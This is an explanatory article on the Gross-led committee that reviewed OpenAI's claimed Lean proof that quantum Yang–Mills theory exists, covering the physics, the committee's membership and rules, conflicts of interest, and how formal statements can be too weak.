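# The committee led by David Gross that reviewed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof

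## Yang–Mills theory, the prize problem and OpenAI's announcement

Yang–Mills theory is the type of field theory that physicists use to describe the strong and weak nuclear forces. Electromagnetism is its simplest case. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills formulated the theory in 1954, and physicists have relied on its quantum version since the 1970s, although nobody had proved that the quantum version exists as a mathematical object. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal AI model had found a proof.

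OpenAI gave the proof to David Gross, a Nobel laureate at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in Santa Barbara, instead of posting it. Gross formed a committee of five scientists, including himself, to check it. The committee kept the material private while it worked. On 10 November it said it was satisfied with the central result, the existence of "pure" Yang–Mills theory, which has force fields and no matter particles. On 25 November it released everything else it held, without an assessment.

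### What Yang and Mills wrote down

A field assigns a quantity to every point of space and time. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), a Chinese article on the announcement, uses clocks to explain what a gauge field does. A quantum field has a phase at every point, which one can picture as the hand of a clock. Moving every clock in the world forward by an hour changes nothing of substance, since Beijing is still an hour behind Tokyo. Physicists call that a symmetry. But if each town sets its clock however it likes, a traveller from Beijing can't make sense of the clocks in Tokyo without a table of conversions from each place to the next. The gauge field provides those conversions.

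The entries in the table depend on how each town set its clock, so they mean little by themselves. But suppose someone carries a clock around a closed loop, converting at every step, and compares it on return with a clock that stayed at home. If the two disagree, resetting the towns' clocks will not remove the disagreement. Electric and magnetic fields are this mismatch around very small loops. In *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, the official description of the prize problem, Jaffe and Witten write the table as A and the mismatch as F = dA, where d is a kind of derivative. Maxwell's equations for empty space then become dF = 0 and d∗F = 0, where the star is an operation that exchanges the electric and magnetic parts.

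Yang and Mills replaced the clock hand with something that can turn in more ways, such as a ball. The order of two turns makes no difference to a clock hand, but a ball tipped forward and then rolled left ends up facing a different way than if it is rolled first and tipped second. The set of allowed turns is called the gauge group. When their order matters, the mismatch gains a second term, A∧A, which multiplies the field by itself, so the full formula is F = dA + A∧A. Yang–Mills waves therefore interact with one another, whereas light waves in Maxwell's theory pass straight through each other. Mathematicians know only a few exact solutions even of the classical Yang–Mills equations.

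In 1954 the theory also had a defect. Its waves travel at the speed of light, so its particles should have no mass, and some of them should carry charge, but nobody had ever seen a massless charged particle. According to DoNews, Yang recalled in 2019 that he and Mills had hesitated for a long time before publishing. They went ahead because the theory was "very very beautiful", and because field theory had no exact mathematical description yet, so a better understanding might later remove the problem. Wolfgang Pauli had reached a similar result earlier but had not published it.

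Yang's bet succeeded in two different ways. For the weak force, physicists added the Higgs field, which gives the force's carriers their mass. The strong force needed no such addition, because the quantum behaviour of the theory itself solved the problem, in particular through asymptotic freedom. The force weakens at short distances, so that quarks very close together barely feel it, and strengthens as they move apart. Gross shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics for the discovery of asymptotic freedom. Yang–Mills theory with the gauge group SU(3) and quarks is called quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the accepted theory of the strong force.

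### Fifty years of use without a proof

Asymptotic freedom explains much of why physicists managed to use Yang–Mills theory. Where the force is weak, they can treat it as a small correction to the motion of free particles, calculate further corrections, and compare the total with experiment. This method, called perturbation theory, fails at long distances, where the force is strong. The standard example is the proton, most of whose mass comes from the motion and interactions of the quarks and gluons inside it and can't be calculated as a series of small corrections.

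For such cases physicists use a lattice, a grid of points that stands in for continuous spacetime. The predictions of a quantum field theory are averages over every configuration the field could take, each weighted by exp(−S), where S = (1/4g²)∫Tr F∧∗F adds up the squared mismatch over all of spacetime and g sets the strength of the force. This formula is for "Euclidean" spacetime, in which time behaves like a fourth direction of space. In the continuum the average runs over infinitely many variables and, taken literally, has no meaning. On a finite grid it becomes an ordinary integral over a finite table of conversions, with one group element for each link between neighbouring points, and a computer can estimate it. According to Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026), lattice calculations have accounted for the proton's mass from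 first principles.

Physicists had two methods that agreed with experiment, but nobody could define the theory behind them. Chatterjee (2019), in the lecture slides *Yang–Mills for mathematicians*, calls it remarkable that physicists compute such accurate predictions "without really understanding what these objects are". The physics blogger 4gravitons (2026), in *Yang-Mills Exists*, is less concerned, arguing that the shortcuts normally do no harm and that a rigorous proof would matter only in a controversial corner case where sceptics refuse to accept an approximation. The problem was prestigious, but it looked too hard and not urgent enough to build a career on. Most physicists also did not know enough mathematics to work on it, and most mathematicians did not know enough physics.

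To get from a grid to continuous spacetime, a mathematician has to take two limits and prove that a well-defined theory remains after both.

The continuum limit is what the lattice theory tends to as the grid spacing shrinks to zero. The averages might diverge, or they might converge to those of a theory in which nothing interacts. To avoid both, one has to adjust g at every spacing so that the physics at a fixed distance stays the same. According to asymptotic freedom, g² must fall towards zero as the grid gets finer, but very slowly, roughly as one over the logarithm of the inverse spacing. Physicists took this as good reason to believe that the limit exists, but it does not prove that it does.

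Calculations start in a finite box, often one with its opposite faces glued together (a torus), and the box must then grow without bound. The difficulty in this infinite-volume limit is at long distances, where the force is strong and asymptotic freedom doesn't help. Jaffe and Witten thought known methods could probably be extended to construct the theory on a torus, but they saw nothing in those methods that suggested how to take the infinite-volume limit.

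### The prize problem and its two halves

The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, announced its Millennium Prizes in Paris on 24 May 2000. *The Millennium Prize Problems*, by Carlson, Jaffe and Wiles, describes a US$7 million fund divided equally among seven problems, with no time limit. Quantum Yang–Mills theory is one of the seven. Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten wrote its official description, and Jaffe is one of the five members of Gross's committee.

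The task is to prove that, for any compact simple gauge group, such as SU(2) or SU(3), a non-trivial quantum Yang–Mills theory exists on all of four-dimensional spacetime and has a mass gap.

Proving existence, the first half of the problem, requires showing that the averages converge and that the result satisfies axioms at least as strong as those in two published lists. The list that matters most for OpenAI's proof, by Konrad Osterwalder and Robert Schrader, gives conditions under which a theory built in four-dimensional Euclidean space yields a quantum field theory with ordinary time, a lowest-energy state and no influence faster than light. Many theories unrelated to Yang–Mills could satisfy such axioms, so Jaffe and Witten add further requirements. The theory must contain local quantum fields that correspond to the gauge-invariant expressions one can build from F, and at short distances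 these fields must behave as asymptotic freedom predicts. Much of the committee's work concerned this point.

The second half of the problem is the mass gap. If the vacuum, the state with no particles, is assigned zero energy, the theory has a mass gap when, for some Δ > 0, no state has an energy between zero and Δ. Electromagnetism has no gap because photons can have arbitrarily little energy. The strong force is short-ranged, which requires a gap. With a gap, correlations between distant points decay at least as fast as exp(−C·distance), for any C below Δ. Experiments and simulations both support a gap in QCD, but Jaffe and Witten could not point to any convincing theoretical calculation of it, even a non-rigorous one.

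OpenAI's result covers only existence, so it does not meet the terms of the prize, which also require a proof of the mass gap. Existence is a large step, though 4gravitons stresses that it is just the first. When Jaffe and Witten wrote, nobody had an example of an interacting relativistic field theory in four dimensions that satisfied any reasonable set of axioms. The successes were all in two or three dimensions, or in a finite box. Jaffe and Witten also suspected that the two parts of the problem might help each other, since a gap that stays open as the box grows could be a main tool for reaching infinite volume. A proof of existence alone has to reach infinite volume without that tool.

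### What Lean does

OpenAI's proof came in two forms, an informal proof in ordinary mathematical prose and a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. An author first writes the definitions and the theorem in Lean (together, the formal statement), then the steps of the proof. The program accepts a step only if it follows from what came before by fixed logical rules. An author can leave a step unproven by writing "sorry", and the program counts these gaps. When OpenAI published Lean files for ten other results in August 2026, it reported a "sorry" count of zero, which means that no step remains unproven (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

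Checking a proof in Lean removes the worry that a mistake is buried deep in a long argument, but it doesn't show that the definitions are right. For example, if "prime" were defined to mean "odd", Lean would accept a proof that nine is prime.

 

Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in the committee's statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that the hard question for a problem like Yang–Mills is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced", which a computer cannot settle.

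### The announcement of 26 October

OpenAI had put its August results straight onto the internet, as a 249-page collection of manuscripts, explanations written by the model, and the Lean files. By late October it had reason to release results differently. On 8 September it had announced that an internal model had solved another of the Clay problems, by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids can break down in finite time. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of unpublished progress he had made on a related problem with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the rival company Anthropic, and that it had then adopted their method.

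OpenAI denied this. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) gives the company's start date for the effort as 1 September. Its mathematician Sébastien Bubeck told reporters, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models". But he also dated the proof itself to the weekend before the announcement, when, by Buckmaster's account, the news had already reached OpenAI. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the proof follows a method similar to the pair's. None of this shows that OpenAI copied their work, but it does explain why a bare denial left people unsatisfied.

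OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the 26 October post, attributes the new approach to feedback from academic communities. It covers the physics result and two others. In mathematics, the model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a statement about how waves spread out, and with it the Kakeya conjecture on the size of sets that contain a line segment in every direction. In computer science, it disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow any algorithm for certain logic puzzles must be.

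OpenAI described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that someone still had to turn into scientific understanding. To do this, it had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to study each result. According to DoNews, their job was to read and verify the proof, write a clear explanation, trace the earlier work it draws on, and decide how to release the material to the public. The shepherds chose a different release plan for each of the three results, and only Gross's group held its material back.

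OpenAI made three physics claims, each broader than the last. The first is that pure Yang–Mills theory exists. The second is that QCD, which adds quarks, also exists; Jaffe and Witten had listed this extension as a natural sequel to the prize problem. The third is that there is a "completion" of the Standard Model, the theory that covers all the known elementary particles and every force except gravity. A completion is a larger theory that reproduces the Standard Model at accessible distances and still makes sense at arbitrarily short ones. Physicists doubt that the Standard Model has a continuum limit by itself, because part of it lacks asymptotic freedom. OpenAI described this last result as "a mathematically rigorous existence proof" of "a unified completion of the Standard Model", according to the quotation that theHigherGeometer (2026) circulated on the social network Mastodon along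 with a fierce attack on it.

The Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics' *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* presents QCD and the completions as the main result and Yang–Mills existence as a "subproblem". But Yang–Mills existence is the part of the package that mathematicians had been asking about since 2000, and the only part that the committee had assessed by the end of November.

OpenAI said little about how the model found the proof. It gave a rough timeline, and 4gravitons notes that this puts the result before Ethan Sussman and Alpöge, who were working on the same problem with AI tools, posted their unfinished work online. It was Alpöge's second race with OpenAI in two months. The timeline is OpenAI's own account, and outsiders could not compare the two efforts while the committee held the proof.

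The French journalist Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, put the written material at 1,147 pages. On 5 November he reported that the committee hoped to publish the Lean version the following week, and that the written material would be published later.

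## Who was on the committee and what rules it followed

According to 4gravitons, OpenAI picked only Gross, and he recruited Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Douglas and colleagues later wrote that OpenAI had come to them with a claim they "had neither expected nor solicited". They therefore had to set their own rules while the work was under way.

The committee also had little time. SecurityLab's *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик* (2026), a Russian news article, dates the model's first proof to September and the completed Lean check to October. The committee therefore had the finished Lean version for less than six weeks before its verdict of 10 November. Split equally among the members, the 1,147 pages of written material would come to about 230 pages each.

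### The five members

Gross discovered asymptotic freedom in 1973 with his student Frank Wilczek, and David Politzer found it independently. Gross therefore knew a main feature the committee had to look for. In 1980 he and Witten solved a simplified lattice gauge theory in two dimensions. But these were physics calculations, and 4gravitons points out that Gross has no reputation for the kind of mathematical work in OpenAI's proof.

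Jaffe and James Glimm did much to found constructive field theory, the branch of mathematics that builds quantum field theories and proves that they satisfy axioms. Starting in the late 1960s, they built interacting theories in two dimensions and then worked on three. To take the continuum and infinite-volume limits there, they first proved estimates that hold however short the distances become. A four-dimensional proof needs similar estimates under much harder conditions. Osterwalder and Schrader worked out their axioms at Harvard, where Jaffe taught. In the 1980s Jaffe also wrote papers with Tadeusz Balaban, who made one of the most sustained attempts to control the continuum limit of lattice Yang–Mills theory.

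Jaffe and Witten wrote the prize description, and the committee could ask one of them if anyone doubted whether a theorem met it. Jaffe was also president of the Clay Mathematics Institute when it announced the prizes.

He has also long been interested in how mathematicians assign credit. In 1993 he and Frank Quinn published an essay on results that physicists reach without proof. They wanted authors to label speculation as speculation, and a large share of the credit to be reserved for whoever supplied the proof. OpenAI's result reversed that situation, since the proof arrived before anyone outside the company understood it.

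Douglas is a string theorist who wrote a status report on the Yang–Mills problem for the Clay Institute in 2004. The page *quantization of Yang-Mills theory* on nLab, a wiki for mathematicians and physicists, sums up the progress in that report as "essentially none". Douglas has followed the problem for about twenty years, according to 4gravitons, and that is good preparation for recognising where the steps of a new argument come from. In a 2020 essay, "How Will We Do Mathematics in 2030?", he also predicted that mathematicians would use computer-checked mathematics far more widely within a decade.

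4gravitons calls Klebanov and Nekrasov smart, mathematically capable physicists but knows of no direct connection between either of them and the existence problem. Both have worked on Yang–Mills theory for decades, but mostly on supersymmetric versions, in which an extra symmetry relates matter to forces and makes some exact calculations possible. In 2000, Klebanov and Matthew Strassler used string theory to describe one such theory that confines its particles, as QCD confines quarks. Klebanov has more recently worked on lattice versions of two-dimensional gauge theories. In 2002, Nekrasov found a formula that adds up the effects of instantons, which are field configurations that perturbation theory misses. This background would help them judge whether a set of definitions describes the right physics, but it is less useful for checking a long chain of estimates.

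### Where the committee was thin

Jaffe was the only member who had spent a career on rigorous constructions. If he misread an estimate in the informal proof, the others were unlikely to catch it. This was less serious for the pure Yang–Mills result, because a computer had checked the estimates in Lean, but the committee then needed somebody who could read Lean.

None of the five was best known for work in formal proof, though Douglas had written about it. That skill matters when checking AI-written proofs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, warns readers to test AI-written Lean code before trusting it. In many cases, including OpenAI's large October release of mathematics papers, nobody had yet run those tests systematically.

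Lean experts could not have done the job by themselves either. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet’s 3 More Math and Science Results*, recalls that people who examined the Lean files for the Navier–Stokes result worried that the computer had verified a weaker statement than the one OpenAI had published. To notice such a gap, a reader has to know both what the code means and what the theorem should mean, and very few people know both for Yang–Mills theory.

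According to SecurityLab, the reviewers used OpenAI's own Astra model to study the code and acknowledged that their understanding of the proof was still incomplete. Using Astra was understandable given the length of the proof and the size of the committee, but it meant relying on a product of the company whose proof they were reviewing. If Astra and the internal model that wrote the proof share a weakness, such as interpreting definitions too loosely, Astra would probably miss the resulting errors.

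The risk is in the explanations of what the definitions say, where the committee most needed an independent view. The logic is not affected, because Lean accepts or rejects each step without using Astra. Another review could reduce the risk with little extra work by having a second company's model explain the same definitions and investigating every disagreement.

Douglas and colleagues wrote on 25 November that experts "whom we will recruit" would greatly help their later work, and they planned meetings of an "extended group". They had already given their verdict on pure Yang–Mills theory.

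### The statements of 28 October and 3 November

The committee issued its first statement on 28 October, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Douglas and colleagues later restated its main commitment, which was to check the claim carefully before distributing it. OpenAI had already told outsiders about the plan. Pearl quotes it as saying that the physicists would hold back the AI-produced material and "instead work on writing it up themselves".

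That earlier plan could have taken a long time, because writing a readable account of more than a thousand pages is much slower than checking one formal theorem. If the account had to come first, other researchers might have waited months to see anything.

In their second statement, on 3 November, Douglas and colleagues set a much earlier target. They said they were concentrating on the Lean proof of pure Yang–Mills theory and hoped to release it the following week, as soon as they had validated it. They were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the Lean version agreed with the informal proof. They no longer required a finished explanation before releasing the code. Lausson reported the new timetable under a headline about pressure from mathematicians, though Douglas and colleagues gave no reason for it in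 their statement.

The committee sensibly started with pure Yang–Mills theory. This was the subject of OpenAI's narrowest physics claim, and the reviewers could compare that claim with a published standard, the prize description. No standard that precise existed for a completion of the Standard Model. Starting with Yang–Mills also let the committee finish one useful piece of work without having to understand all of OpenAI's physics claims.

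Douglas and colleagues also promised periodic updates and said they would announce any release of AI-produced material "a full day in advance". The notice gives all interested researchers the chance to start reading at the same time. Without it, friends of the committee could easily get a head start.

They attached a separate document listing the committee's rules and procedures. The statements themselves also contain several working rules:

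- The committee should follow a policy that it could apply to any claimant, whether or not the claimant is OpenAI.
- Other researchers may submit work on four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory, but they keep control of it and can publish whenever they like.
- The committee does not promise to review every submission, but it will publish its assessment of each one that it decides to review.
- The review covers the fairness of the attribution as well as the correctness of the proof.

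The first rule is hard to follow because other researchers decide when to publish their own work, while OpenAI had left that decision to the committee. Any delay the committee imposed therefore affected only OpenAI's proof, even though the committee intended a general policy.

The committee kept to most of its timetable. It had published the Lean material by 12 November, when SecurityLab reported on it. It is less clear whether the committee gave the one-day notice. On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues announced that they were releasing the remaining files "today" and did not mention an earlier notice.

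### Money, confidentiality and control

Neither the 3 November nor the 25 November statement mentions payment, a confidentiality agreement or conflicts of interest. The reviewers of OpenAI's Exponential Time Hypothesis result reportedly worked without pay and signed no confidentiality agreement. Gross's committee may have made different arrangements with OpenAI, since the two groups had different leaders and chose different ways to release their material.

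If OpenAI paid the reviewers, critics would have an obvious reason to discount a favourable verdict. But unpaid review also draws criticism. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, which protests against a Caltech event where contestants would use AI to try to solve open problems, complains that companies announce results and leave mathematicians to verify them as "unpaid labor". A professional society could solve both problems by collecting money from the companies and paying reviewers it chose itself.

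The committee's own account suggests that it chose to keep material confidential and was not bound by a contract. Douglas and colleagues call withholding it "our decision" and describe it as a judgment call. On 25 November they released everything they still held, which they probably would not have done if they had promised OpenAI to keep it private, unless OpenAI had agreed to the release. SecurityLab also reports that OpenAI let the group decide when to share the proof with other researchers.

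The committee's control was limited, however. OpenAI announced the result, that Yang–Mills theory exists, before the committee had published anything and two weeks before any outside reviewer confirmed it. OpenAI also decided what material the committee received, and on 25 November the members could only promise to release more "if and when it arrives".

The arrangement also gave the members an advantage over other people studying the same problem, who did not know how OpenAI's construction worked until the members released the Lean proof. OpenAI acknowledged the difficulty in its announcement, and Pearl quotes the company as saying that the choice of shepherds "shapes who gets involved first and creates asymmetry of information". Pearl compares the plan, if taken to extremes, to a film warlord handing out water to his parched subjects.

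The original plan would have increased this advantage. OpenAI said it did not want academic credit for its models' discoveries, so whoever wrote the first readable account could expect much of the attention. A reviewer in that position has a reason to hope the proof is right, and perhaps a reason not to hurry its release. Nothing in the committee's conduct shows that this influenced anyone, but a future review could avoid the problem by having one group check the proof and another write the exposition.

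The members also had close professional ties. Nekrasov was Gross's doctoral student at Princeton, and the two later wrote papers together. Klebanov was Gross's colleague there and also a co-author. Douglas and Nekrasov wrote a well-known review article together in 2001. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field this small, and they don't suggest bias towards OpenAI. But the five members' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who had never worked together, because a junior colleague may find it hard to contradict the chair.

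The Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP), where Gross is a permanent member, published the committee's statements and described its task as interpreting an AI result. The five scientists signed the statements in their own names, so the verdict is theirs and not the institute's. Nathaniel Craig, another permanent member of KITP, is reportedly also a visiting scientist at OpenAI, but he was not on the committee.

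### Why choose famous physicists?

4gravitons thinks OpenAI obviously wanted Gross's approval because many theoretical physicists regard him as a pillar of their community. If the aim had been only to find errors, a specialist in constructive field theory would have been a more natural first choice.

Mathematicians had already seen OpenAI benefit from respected names. In October the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accused the company of claiming legitimacy from an advisory group on mathematics and AI while ignoring its main advice. The group had opened its first statement by saying AI companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models. The complaint applies only partly to the Yang–Mills review, since OpenAI let the physicists decide about release and accepted a delay. But the company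 could benefit from Gross's name as soon as he agreed to take part, whatever he concluded.

There is still a reasonable case for the choice, and part of it also comes from 4gravitons. Before the announcement, the blogger had expected AI to struggle with the existence problem for social reasons, because researchers disagreed about which assumptions were acceptable. One person might be convinced they had solved the problem while another found the solution worthless. A correct proof might have restarted that argument if an unknown reviewer had checked it. Gross and Jaffe could at least get physicists and mathematicians to look at the same theorem.

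Established scientists also have a lot to lose by endorsing a bad proof, and little need for OpenAI's favour. Douglas and colleagues reported that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to support the claim, and that the proof did not properly credit earlier work. These findings are the strongest evidence of the committee's independence, because a panel that OpenAI had recruited only to endorse the proof would have had little reason to publish either of them.

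The alternatives also had conflicts of interest. Few people had worked seriously on the problem, and some of the most active, such as Sussman and Alpöge, were competing with OpenAI to solve it. Specialists whose papers the model had drawn on would have had an interest in how much credit they received. Gross was at least not a competitor, and he recruited Jaffe, who had much of the mathematical experience that Gross lacked. The decision to stop at five members was more doubtful, because a couple of experienced Lean users and a second constructive field theorist would have filled the largest gaps in expertise.

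## Testing whether the theorem is about Yang–Mills theory

Lean can't check whether a theorem's definitions are the right ones, so the committee had to compare every definition in OpenAI's formal statement with what physicists and mathematicians mean by the same words.

OpenAI's earlier releases gave the reviewers reason to worry. In October the company published Lean code for 290 of its mathematics results, and Xena reports that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in the code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had presented the files only as code that goes with the papers, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the paper's main theorem.

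### Why an existence theorem can be too weak

Some mistakes in a formal statement make it impossible to prove. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Someone might write in Lean that no natural numbers a, b and c solve it. Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but it is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The author will discover the mistake when every attempt at a proof fails.

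With an existence theorem, the more dangerous mistake is to leave out a required property or define it too loosely. The proof has to produce an example with the stated properties, so this mistake lets more objects qualify and makes the proof easier. Lean then accepts the proof, and nothing in its output reveals the mistake.

A finished proof is therefore weaker evidence for the definitions in an existence theorem like the Yang–Mills one than in some other theorems, where a wrong definition would normally make the theorem false. In October the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena knows of nobody who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional entries on the list, and regards the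 success of the proof as by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable because the list is supposed to be complete. If Axiom had defined one of the groups wrongly, the real group would normally be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false.

The Riemann hypothesis was much easier to check, although its proof was enormous. Levent Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean on 20 November, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's main library, already contained the statement, which is short. For every complex number s, if the zeta function ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. (1 is excluded because a Lean function needs a value everywhere, and ζ has none at 1.) Mathlib also had a definition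 of ζ, which mathematicians had read and used before the proof existed. The certifiers therefore had very little to interpret, and computers could check the proof itself.

In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute still expected that understanding why the verified proof works would be "arduous". For Yang–Mills theory, the committee first had to establish what the theorem meant.

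### What Jaffe and Witten require

The prize description is the closest thing to an agreed statement of the Yang–Mills problem, but Jaffe and Witten wrote it in prose. Someone has to turn each of its requirements into a formal definition, and any of those definitions could be too loose.

The theory must exist for every compact simple gauge group. A compact group has a finite extent, like the set of all rotations of a ball, and a simple group has no smaller symmetry group that can be split off. These groups include SU(N) for every N ≥ 2, a few other infinite families, and five exceptional cases. A proof for SU(2) alone would cover only the smallest of them. Electromagnetism's group is excluded because its rotations give the same result in any order.

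The theory must also satisfy axioms at least as strong as those of Osterwalder and Schrader or of Arthur Wightman. Osterwalder and Schrader's axioms concern correlation functions. For n points in Euclidean spacetime, the correlation function Sₙ(x₁, …, xₙ) is the average of the product of the field's values at those points. The axioms are:

- Regularity: the correlation functions are finite once one smooths them over small regions, and they do not grow too fast as n increases.
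- Euclidean symmetry: shifting or rotating all the points together changes nothing, apart from rotating any directions that the fields themselves carry.
- Reflection positivity: if A is any combination of fields at positive times, and ΘA is its complex-conjugated mirror image at negative times, the average of ΘA·A is never negative.
- Exchange symmetry: the order in which one lists the points makes no difference (for fields like those of pure Yang–Mills theory).
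- Clustering: as two groups of points move far apart, the average of their product approaches the product of their averages.

These correlation functions can be turned into an ordinary quantum theory largely because of reflection positivity. In quantum mechanics every state has a squared length, which gives probabilities and so can't be negative. Osterwalder and Schrader use the average of ΘA·A as that squared length. A shift in Euclidean time by t then becomes the operator exp(−tH), where H is the energy, and positivity ensures that no energy lies below that of the vacuum. Euclidean rotations become the symmetries of special relativity, and clustering ensures that there is only one vacuum.

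Even experts can get these conditions slightly wrong. Osterwalder and Schrader's 1973 paper contained an error in the proof that their conditions were sufficient. They repaired it in 1975 by adding the limit on how fast the correlation functions may grow. A formal statement that copied the 1973 conditions would look plausible, but it would lack an assumption needed to construct a quantum theory from them.

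Wightman's axioms describe the fields in ordinary time. Osterwalder and Schrader showed that these axioms follow from the Euclidean axioms, so a proof only has to establish the Euclidean ones.

Of these properties, reflection positivity is easier to get from a lattice than Euclidean symmetry. The standard lattice version of Yang–Mills theory already satisfies reflection positivity, and a limit of nonnegative numbers can't be negative. But *SU(2) Yang-Mills* (2026), a manuscript on criteria for the continuum limit, warns that this argument works only if the correlation functions converge, which needs a separate proof. A square grid looks the same after a quarter turn but not after a turn of 10 degrees, so proving Euclidean symmetry requires showing that this difference disappears as the grid gets finer.

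None of the axioms mentions a gauge group or the curvature F (the mismatch around small loops), so the remaining requirements have to identify the theory as Yang–Mills.

The local fields that the theory must contain correspond to gauge-invariant polynomials in the curvature F and its derivatives. The simplest is Tr F², the trace of the squared curvature at a point. A gauge transformation u changes F into uFu⁻¹ but leaves Tr F² unchanged. In the quantum theory, one can't just multiply F by itself, because products of fields at a single point are usually infinite. The author has to subtract the infinite part, average over a small region, and then show that the result survives the continuum limit. Jaffe and Witten acknowledge that this prevents a perfect one-to-one match between classical expressions and quantum fields.

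*SU(2) Yang-Mills* also includes a check that these fields do not vanish when their average value is subtracted. If they did, the fields would be constants and the theory would contain only its vacuum.

Finally, the correlation functions must behave at short distances as asymptotic freedom predicts. For the gauge group SU(N), the standard calculation gives

1/g²(r) ≈ (11N/24π²) · ln(1/(rΛ)),

where r is a small distance, g(r) is the strength of the force at that distance, and Λ sets the scale at which the force becomes strong. Leading-order perturbation theory then predicts that the correlation between Tr F² at two points a distance r apart, minus the product of their averages, behaves like

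C / (r⁸ · [ln(1/(rΛ))]²),

for some constant C, if one normalises F as Jaffe and Witten do. They also ask for a stress tensor, which is a field that measures energy and momentum, and for an operator product expansion, which is a rule for replacing two nearby fields with a sum of single fields. Someone could write a long theorem about Yang–Mills theory and leave several of these out.

### Two statements that would be too weak

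Two known results illustrate how much can go wrong if a formal statement omits these extra requirements. The committee did not report either as the fault in OpenAI's theorem.

The simplest is the free field, whose particles never interact. Its two-point function determines everything else, because every higher correlation function is a sum over ways of pairing up the points. For four points,

S₄(1,2,3,4) = S₂(1,2)S₂(3,4) + S₂(1,3)S₂(2,4) + S₂(1,4)S₂(2,3).

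In *Formalization of QFT*, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) gave a Lean proof that the free field in four dimensions satisfies the Glimm–Jaffe axioms, a variant of the Osterwalder–Schrader axioms. They published it in March, seven months before OpenAI's announcement. A theorem stating only that some quantum field theory in four dimensions satisfies the axioms would therefore already have had a Lean proof, one that did not involve Yang–Mills theory. Adding a mass gap to the statement would not rule out the free field, since a free field whose particles have mass m has a mass gap of m.

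The lead author, Michael Douglas, also sits on the committee. He had therefore already worked on writing such axioms in Lean, which is useful experience for judging someone else's version.

Including a gauge group in the statement doesn't help much either, unless the rest of the statement makes real use of it. SU(2) has three independent directions of rotation, so one could take three non-interacting copies of the quantum electromagnetic field and call the result the theory "for SU(2)". The same construction works for any compact simple group, with as many copies as the group has directions. The result satisfies the axioms, and each copy has its own curvature from which one can build local fields.

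A loose check of the short-distance behaviour could also mistake free copies of electromagnetism for Yang–Mills theory, because asymptotic freedom makes Yang–Mills theory look more and more like them as the distance shrinks. For the free copies, the correlation between two squared curvatures is exactly C/r⁸. The Yang–Mills prediction differs only by the squared logarithm, which changes very slowly. A formal test that allowed for an error of that size would accept both.

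Jaffe and Witten's word "non-trivial" also needs a careful definition. For a basic field, one can detect interactions by subtracting the three pair products from S₄ and checking whether anything is left. This test fails for Tr F², which is a product of more basic fields. The correlations of such products don't reduce to pairs even when the underlying particles never interact, so the free copies of electromagnetism would pass the test.

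The other example shows that an interaction can disappear in the continuum limit. A scalar field on a four-dimensional grid assigns a single number φ to each point. Each configuration is weighted by exp(−S), where S is the sum of (φₓ − φᵧ)² over neighbouring points x and y, plus a term λφ⁴ (and usually one in φ²) at every point. The field interacts when λ is greater than zero, but in 2021 Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin proved that in four dimensions its continuum limits are all free fields, which don't interact. So if a theorem described its theory only as the continuum limit of an interacting lattice theory, that theory might not interact.

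Physicists expect Yang–Mills theory to keep its interaction as the grid gets finer, because its force changes with distance in the opposite way to the scalar field's. The scalar field's interaction gets weaker at longer distances, so however strong it is at the scale of the grid, almost nothing remains at a fixed distance once the grid is very fine. The Yang–Mills force is weak at the scale of the grid and gets stronger at longer distances. This is a good physical argument, but a formal theorem still needs a condition on the limit itself.

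### The gap in OpenAI's theorem

Douglas and colleagues reported on 25 November that the theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

In that statement they did not identify the missing condition or list the tests. They objected to how the theorem identified the theory, and did not suggest that OpenAI had failed to construct one. The gap was therefore probably in the requirements that distinguish Yang–Mills theory from other theories, such as its local fields or its short-distance behaviour, rather than in the axioms. "A bit" also suggests that the theorem already established a good deal about Yang–Mills theory, since a statement that a free field could satisfy would have been far too weak.

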